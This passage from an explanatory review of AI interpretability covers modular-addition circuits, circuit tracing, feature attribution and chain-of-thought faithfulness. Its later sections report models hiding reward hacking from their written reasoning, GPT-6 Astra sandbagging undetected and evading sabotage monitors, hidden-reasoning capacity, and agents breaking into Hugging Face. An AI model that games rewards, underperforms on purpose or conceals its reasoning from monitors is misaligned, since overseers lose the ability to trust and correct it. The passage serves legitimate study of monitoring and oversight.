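The account also helped explain the training. The network fitted its training pairs early but got most other pairs wrong until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on those pairs rose sharply, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured how heavily the network had relied on the five circles at earlier points in training, and found that the circles had been forming gradually since about pass 1,400. The jump came when weight decay, a constant pressure toward smaller weights, removed what the network had memorised. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes later work that treats grokking as a competition between a memorising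 circuit and a generalising one. This theory predicted that a network could also lose its ability to generalise, and experiments confirmed it.

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) separately tested the account against a set of formal axioms, and the account passed. But the test sorted some of the network's internal values into coarse categories, which limited how much of the internal behaviour it could confirm.

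The original account described what entered and left the layer of neurons, but not how the layer turned one into the other. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explained this step for a closely related design in *Modular addition without black-boxes*. They found that each neuron's contribution works like one thin rectangle under a curve. Adding the rectangles approximates the area under the curve, and a trigonometric identity makes that area proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), the score the network needs. This explanation let them put a limit on the layer's error from its weights alone, without running every pair of numbers through it. Deriving such a limit is a demanding test of understanding, because a record of the layer's outputs is not enough to do it.

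### The Clock and the Pizza

Two networks can learn to do the same addition in different ways. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two network designs to add modulo 59. One used ordinary attention, which moves information between positions in a transformer's input, and the other used attention that was fixed in advance. They concluded that the first network adds angles, as described above, and named this method the Clock. They called the second network's method the Pizza because it works inside the circle.

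The Pizza takes the midpoint between the two numbers. For 10 and 5 on the 12-hour clock, the midpoint lies at 225°, about a quarter of the way from the centre to the rim. Doubling 225° gives 450°, which is the same direction as 90°, so the answer is again 3. For 1 and 2, the midpoint lies at 45°, which doubles to 90°, also 3. All pairs that add up to 3 on the clock have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to identify that line.

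This method fails when the two numbers are directly opposite. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the midpoint can't distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. More generally, the Pizza's scores shrink as the two numbers move apart, by a factor of |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the second network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula for about 75%. One circle gave the right answer for only 32.8% of pairs, but three together reached 91.4%, because each covers pairs on which another fails.

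The Clock and the Pizza give different scores to the same correct answer, so researchers can tell the two methods apart from the outputs alone. That was impossible with the two nine-number networks for "exclusive or".

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. The paper re-examined networks that Zhong's team had published and found that the neurons in the supposed Clock network also receive the sum of the two points, as in the Pizza. Two directions explained more than 99% of the variation in what a group of these neurons received.

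Some of the same researchers had already proposed that all these networks follow one abstract method. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each circle narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and only the right answer is in every group. In the table above, 21 is in the first circle's group but not the second's.

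Whether the networks use one algorithm or two depends partly on how much detail counts as part of the algorithm. But what the neurons receive is a question of fact, and if Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, one of the best-tested explanations in the field needs correcting. The circles and the final cosine formula seem to hold, and the correction would change the middle step, where the original account was least complete.

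This network was also an unusually easy case. Researchers knew from the start that the rule was modular addition and only had to find out how the network computed it. With a language model, they usually have to find out both what the rule is and how the model computes it.

### Tracing circuits in a language model

Anthropic's method for larger models, circuit tracing, explains one output at a time. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe it in roughly these steps:

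1. Train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the original model's layers of neurons using features that are mostly inactive. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to reproduce what the layers do to their input.
2. Put these features in place of the neurons to form a replacement model.
3. Choose one prompt. Add a correction wherever the replacement differs from the original, and hold the attention fixed at the values it had in the original. The corrected model now gives exactly the original's output for that prompt.
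4. Calculate how much each active feature adds to each later one, by multiplying its activation by the weight between them. Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so a program removes the weaker ones. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and sacrifices about 20% of the explained behaviour.
5. Group related features by hand, name the groups, and test the resulting explanation by changing those features in the original model.

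Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's commercial models, using a transcoder with 30 million features. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". The team traced links from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin. They also found a more direct link from Dallas to Austin. They then suppressed the Texas features and activated California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model uses the state as an intermediate step, since a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would give no reason to expect California's capital.

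Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say the examples they published are successes, and that even these capture only a small part of what the model does. When Anthropic announced the method, it estimated that each prompt took a few hours of human effort, even at a length of tens of words. At three hours each, a thousand prompts would take one person about a year and a half of full-time work.

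Several parts of the computation also stay unexplained. The corrections in step 3 have no interpretation, and they can matter a lot. Without them, the best replacement for a smaller research model chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts, after the team had removed the easiest ones. Because the method holds attention fixed, it shows what information moved from one word to another but not why it moved.

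Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode have since replicated and extended the method, and Neuronpedia, an online platform for interpretability research, presents their work. The open-source program *circuit-tracer* draws the graphs for any model that has ready-made transcoders and lets users change features to test them. This makes the graphs much easier to produce, but people still have to interpret them.

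Wider use of cross-layer transcoders has also exposed a possible flaw. In a small logical network whose true circuit is known, a transcoder can rewrite a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps with the same output, and the penalty for using many features can encourage this. In the Dallas example, such an error would link Dallas directly to Austin and leave out Texas. Ameisen and colleagues note that the later steps of the method also work on neurons, so the recent return to studying neurons could avoid this problem, although it would not explain the attention.

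### Counting rules and descriptions

These are practical difficulties, and better tools may reduce them. Some authors argue that a full explanation is impossible in principle.

One such argument is based on counting. An input of ten bits, each 0 or 1, can take 2¹⁰ = 1,024 values. A yes-or-no rule assigns an answer to each, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules. But there are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ descriptions shorter than 100 bits, so fewer than one rule in 2⁹²⁴ can have one. Nearly all rules need a description almost as long as the full table of answers.

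The arithmetic is correct, but training does not pick rules at random from this set. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 addition problems and got nearly all the rest right. If the answers had been random, that training would not have helped with the other problems, and the network would have got about one in 113 of them right. When a network does well on inputs it was not trained on, its rule must contain regularities, which make a shorter description possible.

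No one knows how short a full description of a learned rule can be. A model with 100 billion weights of 16 bits each takes up 1.6 trillion bits. That is far shorter than a table of its answers to every possible prompt, but nobody can read it. The counting argument does not establish whether the description could shrink to a page or only to enough text to fill a library.

*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a related result, the "complexity gap theorem" of 2025, which holds that any explanation significantly simpler than the model must fail on some inputs. This follows if we measure a model's complexity by the length of the shortest program that reproduces its outputs. An explanation that was right on every input would itself be such a program, so it could not be shorter than the shortest one.

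A network with many weights can have a short description. The addition network has 227,000 weights, but one line describes its outputs, and a page or two can explain how it computes them. For a large model, nobody knows how much longer the weights are than the shortest program that produces the same outputs, because no algorithm can calculate that program's length in general.

The theorem, as Cheng states it, also does not specify how many inputs an explanation must get wrong or whether those inputs matter. An explanation that fails once in a billion cases would be excellent for most purposes, but relying on that rarity is dangerous when an opponent can search for the failures, as the ring attack on KataGo shows.

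### Steps that nobody can skip

Stephen Wolfram, the physicist and software developer, calls a process computationally irreducible if there is no quicker way to find out how it ends than to run every step. According to Cheng, Wolfram argues that forcing machine learning to be understandable would keep it from using the power of such processes.

Irreducible processes probably exist, but it is easy to mistake another process for one. The logistic map, which repeatedly replaces x with 4x(1 − x), looks irreducible, but we can find its tenth value without calculating the nine before it. If we write x as (1 − cos φ)/2, each round doubles the angle φ, so the tenth value follows from 1,024 × φ. The doubling also explains why 0.51 and 0.52 end up so far apart. Their angles differ by about 1.15° at the start and by more than three full turns after ten doublings.

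Failure to find a shortcut is weak evidence that none exists. Wolfram's general argument does not show that any particular trained network is irreducible, so someone who thinks a network is irreducible has to show it for that network.

An explanation also may not need a shortcut. The search in AlphaGo Zero applies one short formula repeatedly, and a person can understand every step without being able to guess which move will win. Irreducibility would rule out the foresight that Stein and Raidl require for understanding, but not an accurate account of what each step does.

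### Whether valuable abilities resist rules

Cheng argues by contradiction. If someone could fully explain a language model, a set of human-readable rules would describe its behaviour on every input. Those rules would be an expert system, a program of explicit if-then rules like MYCIN. But expert systems have historically proved weaker than language models, so no such set of rules can exist. Cheng concludes that the valuable abilities of language models are exactly the ones that rules cannot capture.

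The argument uses "expert system" in two senses. In the third step it means any possible set of readable rules, but the historical evidence concerns only the rules that people wrote in the 1980s by interviewing experts. Those systems failed partly because experts could not state what they knew, which does not show that nobody could recover better rules from a trained network. The addition network is a small example of such recovery, because researchers could describe its method with five circles even though its designers never wrote it.

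The premises also don't fully support the conclusion. Even if no set of rules covered everything a language model can do, some of its valuable abilities might still be explainable.

Cheng's deeper argument for pessimism is that words and rules are discrete, so they can't capture quantities that continuously affect one another. His example is Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*. The best angle for the butcher's wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade is, which depends on the force he has just used. But mutual dependence does not by itself prevent a short description. Newton's law of gravitation takes one line, and it describes planets that all pull on one another continuously.

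The remaining part of the argument is about length. A billion if-then rules might describe a language model perfectly without helping a person understand it. Cheng himself accepts that partial explanations have scientific and safety value.

### Whether the question is a mistake

Asking for the rule at all may also be a category mistake. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (Demichelis, 2024) argues that people cannot state the rules by which they name things either. When Plato defined man as a featherless biped, Diogenes brought him a plucked rooster, which also fit the definition. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word could mean the rabbit, its ears or its posture, and pointing does not show which. Demichelis thinks networks face the same problem. One image classifier learned to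 treat snow as the sign of a wolf because all the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow.

This is a good reason not to expect a definition of "wolf" that matches a classifier on every photograph. But the classifier still has a mechanism, since its weights determine its answer for each photograph. It makes sense to ask how they do so, whether or not the explanation resembles a dictionary entry.

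Quine's linguist is also worse off than an interpretability researcher, because he can only watch and listen. Researchers can change a network's activations and see what happens, as they did when they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones. Such experiments narrow down what a feature means but don't settle it. The features labelled "Texas" might equally stand for "the state whose capital is Austin", and the swap would have had the same result.

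Demichelis also recalls a Jorge Luis Borges story in which mapmakers draw a map as large as the empire, and later generations find it useless. An explanation likewise has to leave something out to be useful. The weights already provide a full explanation if "full" means leaving nothing out.

### The cost of finding a circuit

Even when a short explanation exists, it may take too long to find. Suppose a researcher wants the smallest part of a network that gives the same output as the whole on every input. A network's units can act as logic gates, as the "exclusive or" example shows, so engineers can turn any logical formula into a network that outputs 1 when the input satisfies the formula and 0 when it does not. The smallest part is empty exactly when no input satisfies the formula, because an empty part always outputs 0. A fast way to find the smallest part of any network would therefore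 also be a fast way to tell whether any formula can be satisfied. No known method does this quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Researchers have proved similar hardness results for many versions of circuit discovery.

These results concern the worst case. Engineers can routinely determine whether formulas with very many variables can be satisfied, because formulas from real problems tend to have structure that a program can exploit. Trained networks may have helpful structure too, and the circles in the addition network are an example. Researchers can also accept a circuit that is not the smallest, or that works only on the kinds of input they care about.

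An approximate explanation of a network leaves some uncertainty about how it will perform. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to turn explanations into mathematical guarantees. They trained small transformers to pick the largest of several numbers, then used 102 strategies to prove lower bounds on the networks' accuracy. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of how the network worked, and more faithful explanations led to tighter bounds. But every approximate explanation leaves small, patternless errors. Many of these may cancel out in practice, but a proof that cannot describe them has to allow for all of them adding up.

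### Layered explanations and a theory of learning

People explain other complicated machines in layers. A programmer, for example, can explain why a spreadsheet shows the wrong total without mentioning transistors. The addition network also has layers. The top layer is modular addition, followed by the five circles, the rectangles that the neurons add up, and finally the weights. Each layer is useful for different questions. The circles explain why the network needs more than one frequency, but someone who wants to predict what happens if a particular neuron fails has to look at the neurons.

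A full explanation is more reasonable to ask for if it comes in layers, because nobody has to hold every detail in mind at once. This layering helps only if the upper layers are accurate enough that a reader can usually ignore the ones below, as they are for the addition network. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the groups of features in the Dallas example form an upper layer for one prompt, but researchers don't yet know how many such groups they would need to explain the whole model.

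Another hope is a general theory of deep learning. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that one is already emerging, and propose calling it learning mechanics. They point to simplified networks whose training mathematicians can solve exactly, and to limiting cases, such as infinitely wide networks, that simplify the equations. Simple laws already describe some overall behavior, such as how performance improves with scale. Researchers can increasingly separate the effects of settings like the learning rate, and very different networks often behave similarly.

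The theory Simon and colleagues have in mind would describe averages and overall statistics rather than guarantee worst-case behaviour. This partly answers Stein and Raidl's worry that tiny changes can alter a training run. Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following any single molecule, and a theory of learning might predict how well a type of network will generalise without predicting any one network's weights. But it would mainly reduce learning opacity. A person who wants to know why a network rejected a particular loan application would learn little from it. Simon and colleagues leave the inner workings of particular networks largely to mechanistic interpretability. They compare that field to biology and their own, learning mechanics, to physics.

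Researchers have begun to combine the two approaches for modular addition. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) claims to fully interpret simple two-layer networks and explain how training produces them. Each neuron gives a noisy signal, but the neurons on the same circle are spread evenly around it, so their errors cancel. During training, different circles compete within each neuron, and the one that starts out strongest and best aligned wins, so the random starting weights largely decide which circle the neuron joins.

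Even this result holds only under some conditions. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) shows that a single neuron trained alone on the task need not settle on one circle. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that engineers still train large networks with methods found mostly by trial and error, and nobody can yet use a language model's starting weights to predict what its neurons will come to represent.

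## Explanations that do not match the decision

Since 2023, researchers have studied how one small network adds numbers, and they still disagree about the middle step. A bank that has to say why its network refused a loan needs an explanation sooner. It usually runs a separate program that lists inputs as the reasons for the refusal or, if the system is a language model, prompts the model for an explanation. Both methods give post-hoc explanations, which take little effort to produce and often read well, but neither guarantees that the explanation matches the computation.

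An explanation is faithful if it matches the network's computation, and plausible if it convinces its reader. Suppose the network refused a loan because of the applicant's postcode, but the explanation given is her low income. If her income is low, she may well believe this explanation even though it is false. A printout of every multiplication in the network would be completely faithful but would convince nobody. Researchers can measure plausibility by asking people, but to measure faithfulness they have to experiment on the system, for example by raising the income on the form and checking whether the network still refuses the loan.

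An explanation can also be partly faithful to the model's decision. It may identify the inputs that mattered but misrepresent how they worked together, a common fault in the most widely used methods.

### Dividing the credit among the inputs

Feature attribution gives each input a number for how much it contributed to an output. A "feature" here is an input such as income, not something the network represents internally. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, makes many altered copies of a case and records the model's output for each. It then fits a weighted sum of the inputs to those outputs, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. A saliency map applies attribution to a photograph, often by colouring each pixel according to how strongly a small change in it would change the output. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, uses a formula that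 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its players.

A loan rule might give an applicant one point if she has both a steady income and a clean repayment record, and no points otherwise. Calculating the Shapley values for an applicant who has both involves starting with neither condition, adding them one at a time in each possible order, and measuring how much the score rises at each step.

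| Order | Rise from income | Rise from record |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0 | 1 |
| Record first | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A second rule gives half a point for each condition. Each condition adds 0.5 in either order, so the averages are again 0.5 and 0.5. A third rule gives one point if at least one condition is met. Whichever condition comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each again averages 0.5.

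| Rule | Income | Record | Score if she loses one condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both conditions needed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Half a point for each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Either condition enough | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

An applicant who asks how a missed payment would change her score gets the same explanation under all three rules, although she would lose the whole point under one, half of it under another and none of it under the third. The attributions correctly show how to split the point fairly between the two conditions, but not what happens to the score when one condition is no longer met, which is what she asked.

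LIME can have the same problem. If it tries all four combinations under the first rule and weights them equally, the best-fitting sum is 0.5 for income plus 0.5 for the record, minus 0.25. This sum is wrong by 0.25 in all four cases, but a user who looks at a chart with two equal bars won't know that something is missing unless they also check the error.

Shapley values also depend on the starting point used for comparison. If that is someone who already has a steady income, then under the first rule, the repayment record gets all the credit. With 20 inputs there are more than a million combinations to try, so programs usually estimate the values from a sample or use a shortcut that works for a particular type of model.

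### Testing the attributions

If a saliency map shows what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the map. Adebayo, Kim and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by replacing a trained image-recognition network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting from the output end. Some methods' maps changed substantially, as they should. The maps from a method called Guided Backpropagation barely changed, even when the upper layers, which choose between categories, had random weights.

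In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so a picture of a shoe might be labelled a shirt, and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. Some methods still produced maps that neatly outlined the object. The researchers compared these methods to an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any training. A map that outlines a bird looks like a good explanation of the answer "bird", which is probably why the fault went unnoticed.

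These are minimum requirements. Passing shows that a method's maps depend on the model's weights, but the maps could still be misleading. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024). Their main result covers methods that are complete and linear, two properties that sound desirable. Completeness means the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its output at the starting point. Linearity means the attributions for the sum of two models are the sums of their attributions. SHAP has both properties. For any such method, and for a class of models as varied as neural networks, a user can do no better than guess when inferring from the attributions how the output would respond to a changed input.

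The three loan rules are a small example of why this happens, since they have the same attributions but respond differently. The theorem describes what attributions can guarantee across a whole class of models, so a particular bank's model might be well-behaved enough for them to be informative, but the user would have to establish that separately. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing the question first, then running the model to answer it. For the loan, two runs are enough, one without the income and one without the clean record.

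### Explaining a network that has learned nothing

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found spots in the salmon's brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many spots without correcting for those that would pass by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on explaining AI needs a similar shock, because attribution, probes, autoencoders and some methods for finding circuits can all return convincing explanations of networks with random weights.

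The paper's own salmon is BERT, a language model from Google, with its weights replaced by random numbers. Given 300 sentences from film reviews, some of its activations correlated with whether the review was favourable. A probe of the kind that researchers used on AlphaZero also predicted this better than chance. Correcting for the number of correlations would remove the first result. The probe's success is harder to dismiss, so the paper proposes running the same analysis on many randomised copies of the network and calculating

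p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (number of copies + 1)

With 100 copies, the lowest possible value is about 0.01. The paper applied this test to probes for three kinds of information.

| What the probe predicts | Trained network compared with guessing | Trained network compared with random copies |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is favourable (BERT) | better at every layer | not reliably better at any layer |
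| Part of speech (BERT) | better | reliably better only in the middle layers |
| Location of a named place (Pythia-160m) | much better, even before the first layer | clearly better by the last layers |

Random copies do well because a probe can still recover a word like "awful" after it has passed through layers of random arithmetic. The probe's accuracy is therefore not evidence that BERT has learned anything about sentiment, although it may have. The probing study of AlphaZero avoided this problem by including an untrained network for comparison.

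Incompatible explanations may fit the same trained network equally well, a deeper problem that random copies can't solve. In the paper's example, two internal units each copy the input, and the output is on if either unit is on. A researcher who switches off the first unit finds that the output stays correct, and could conclude that the second unit produces it. Another researcher who switches off the second unit would conclude the opposite. Preferring the smallest explanation doesn't help, because the two are the same size. Forcing on each unit separately while the input is off does help, because the output comes on each time, which shows that both units are connected to it. In a large network nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between the explanations, so the paper recommends reporting every explanation that fits the evidence instead of picking one.

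Researchers seldom check whether people understand the explanations, either. According to Bug's *Samo 0,7 % objašnjive AI testirano na ljudima*, a Croatian press report, a team at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory reviewed 18,254 papers on explainable AI from the past decade. Only 253 mentioned evaluation by people, and 126, or 0.7%, backed their claims with tests on people. The team had expected 30–40%. Some of the other papers may be about mathematics or software and have no users to test, so the share is probably higher among papers on methods meant to help people, but it would have to be many times higher to be respectable. These tests also mostly measure whether an explanation makes sense or is useful to its reader, so an explanation could easily pass them and still not match how the model reached its decision.

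### How Claude says it adds

Language models can explain themselves in sentences, which makes their explanations more plausible than a bar chart. Lindsey and colleagues traced the circuits that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the sum, and the other computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

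One language model, when asked how it had added two numbers, described carrying the 1, as children learn to do at school. A reader would have no reason to doubt this reply, but circuit tracing showed two parallel paths instead. Tracing gives only an approximate picture, but it is enough to distinguish those paths from a sequence with a carried 1. The mismatch is not very surprising, because the model learned to describe addition from people's written descriptions. It learned to add by whatever computation made the right answer more likely, and training never required that computation to match the description.

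The model gave this explanation after it had answered. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and each word becomes input for the words that follow. This gives readers a better reason to trust the chain of thought, because it can be part of the computation.

Anthropic researchers tested this trust in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly made the difference, so the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. In another experiment, models learned during training to earn rewards by exploiting a planted flaw in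 the scoring. They exploited it in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings their reasoning mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

Following a hint takes so little work, though, that a model can do it without writing anything down. Harder tasks may be different. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) cites two stress tests that used tasks the models could only do well by reasoning in writing. The models struggled to perform as well while hiding what they were doing from a monitor that read the text. Low disclosure rates for hints are therefore weak evidence about long, complicated plans. But a chain of thought that shows nothing suspicious is no reassurance about anything a model can do without writing.

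### How much reasoning can stay unwritten

How much a model can compute without writing depends partly on its design. An ordinary transformer passes information upward through its layers and can send a result back to the first layer only by writing a word. A long enough chain of steps, each depending on the one before, therefore has to pass through the text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest chain of computation a model can carry out between one readable point and the next.

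They count steps as complexity theorists do. A step either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to a single number. Operations that can happen at the same time count as one step of depth, so adding up eight numbers takes three steps (four pairs, then two, then one). In the nine-number network for "exclusive or", the first layer takes four steps: one to multiply by the weights, two to add three numbers, and one to cut negative values to zero. The output takes two more, for a total of six.

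The definition, though, refers to the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function, and a shallower one exists here. It adds the two switches, then applies a single function that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, for a total of two steps. Nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit for a large network, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues report upper limits on its depth. For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, the limit is 11,662 steps at its maximum text length, and doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps.

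Other designs behave very differently.

| Design | Where hidden steps can build up | What the depth grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | within the pass that produces one word | number of layers, and very slowly with text length |
| Recurrent network | also along the text | layers plus text length |
| Hidden "thoughts" in place of written ones | across all the hidden thoughts | layers multiplied by the number of thoughts |
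| Stored memory that people can't read | across separate uses of the model | no fixed limit |

If Gemma 3 27B passed itself a thousand hidden thoughts in place of written words, the same count would exceed ten million steps. The measure is useful for showing how much hidden reasoning is possible, even though it can't show whether a model uses that capacity. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* develops a version that companies could use to disclose how much unwritten reasoning their designs allow.

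The weak point is the assumption that written words are readable, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues make because models learn words from human text. They concede that heavy training for correct answers could make the words less readable. The count also depends on the words meaning what they appear to mean. No calculation from a model's design can establish that, so the model itself has to be tested.

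### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published such tests when it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. They concern monitorability, or how well a reader of a model's reasoning can detect properties of its behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitors, it could underperform on purpose without detection, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden inside innocent-looking text.

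This reverses the reassurance in OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, which presented poor control as a safety advantage because a model that can't shape its reasoning can't easily hide things in it. Forkast, a trade publication, gives a controllability score of 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for Astra. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks.’* quotes a finding from Astra's system card, or safety report, that merely telling the model about a monitor can make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes another finding from the card, that Astra's monitorability was significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most output lengths, so the drop can't simply be a result of Astra writing less.

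OpenAI stresses that the evasion findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The lower count is somewhat reassuring, but it isn't independent of the evasion findings if the flags come partly from reading the chain of thought. A model that writes fewer incriminating things there would collect fewer flags even if it behaved exactly as before. Six days after release, OpenAI added a note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, and that readers should take the limits of monitoring into account.

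The reason for the drop is in dispute. The Information had reported that OpenAI built Astra with recurrent depth, a technique that runs the same layers several times before producing each word. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that monitoring might get harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes" (Fortune, 2026). Tomek Korbak, an alignment researcher at the company, attributed the drop to the models' growing intelligence. He said the drop deeply worried him because chain-of-thought monitoring had no good substitute.

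Running a model's layers three times adds about as much opaque serial depth, or hidden steps per word, as having three times as many layers. Raschka, who writes technical explainers on language models, similarly argues that reusing layers doesn't suppress written reasoning and that a larger model would have the same effect. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* also argues that the number of repetitions limits the hidden depth, which is probably not much greater than in existing models. This argument holds only if the early repetitions for one word can't read what the late repetitions for the previous word stored. Otherwise, hidden reasoning could continue from word to word, and a limit per word would no longer limit the total.

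Anyone with the design could check this, since calculating the depth doesn't require the trained weights. Pachocki said only that OpenAI would share more details later. This part of the problem therefore comes from secrecy, and OpenAI could solve it by publishing the design.

### What a model can put into words

Even an honest description can only include what the describer has access to. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for the part of a model's internal activity that it can report, mainly in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For every word in the model's vocabulary, they calculated a direction in the activations. Pushing the activations in this direction makes the model more likely to produce the word, now or later, on average over a thousand sample texts. The averaging picks out a general readiness to say the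 word rather than the direction's effect in one sentence. They call this tool the Jacobian lens. The J-space is their name for the activity that a few of these directions can describe.

In one experiment, researchers asked the model to think of a sport and name it. The lens showed "soccer" just before the answer. When they swapped the soccer direction for the rugby one, the model named rugby. They then used a separate method to derive patterns for many concepts and split each pattern into the parts inside and outside the J-space. The part inside made up only 6–7% of the pattern's variance, but swapping it put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the part outside, scaled to the same strength, did so in 5%. That 5% fell to zero when the researchers prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space.

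The model can report only a small part of what it represents, and it uses much of the rest. In one test, researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In another test, the model continued a text with short lines and broke them at about the right width, although no character count appeared in the lens. When asked for the length of a line, it answered 46, and numbers then appeared in the lens. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed that answer to 65 but had no effect on where the model broke its lines.

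In the case of 36 and 59, the path that estimates the size of the sum may be one of these automatic computations, which the model can use but not report. That would explain why the model describes the textbook method when asked. Gurnee and colleagues did not test this, but they found that when Claude Opus 4.5 works out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens shows 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. The intermediate results seem to be available to the model in words, but the procedures that produced them may not be.

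The work also supports the idea that the model does some of its reasoning in the text it writes. Removing the strongest J-space activity hurt its answers to school maths problems much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. However, the lens only detects concepts that fit into a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, so a concept it misses may still be in the model. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's study of its own models, though *J-Space*, an explainer on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model.

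### What imperfect explanations are good for

Many researchers accept most of these criticisms and use the methods anyway, because an incomplete explanation can still reveal a mistake. In an early experiment from the 2016 paper on LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed some of its predictions to 27 students who had studied machine learning. Ten trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the students saw LIME's explanations, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

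The researchers had planted a fault that is easy to see once an attribution method highlights part of a picture. In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and colleagues later found that such methods helped much less when users didn't know what fault to look for, especially if it was barely visible. Attribution therefore seems more useful for checking a suspected fault than for finding an unknown one.

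Written reasoning has a stronger record. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, outside investigators used the agents' chains of thought to reconstruct the events. Gizmodo reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who led one of the investigations, said a lack of these transcripts "would have greatly undermined our investigation". The transcripts were useful even though this general kind of reasoning leaves out most of the hints that models use. The Jacobian lens has also had some success in finding problems that the text conceals. In a model that its trainers had made prone to writing malicious code, Gurnee and colleagues found the words "secretly" and "trick" among the internal readings.

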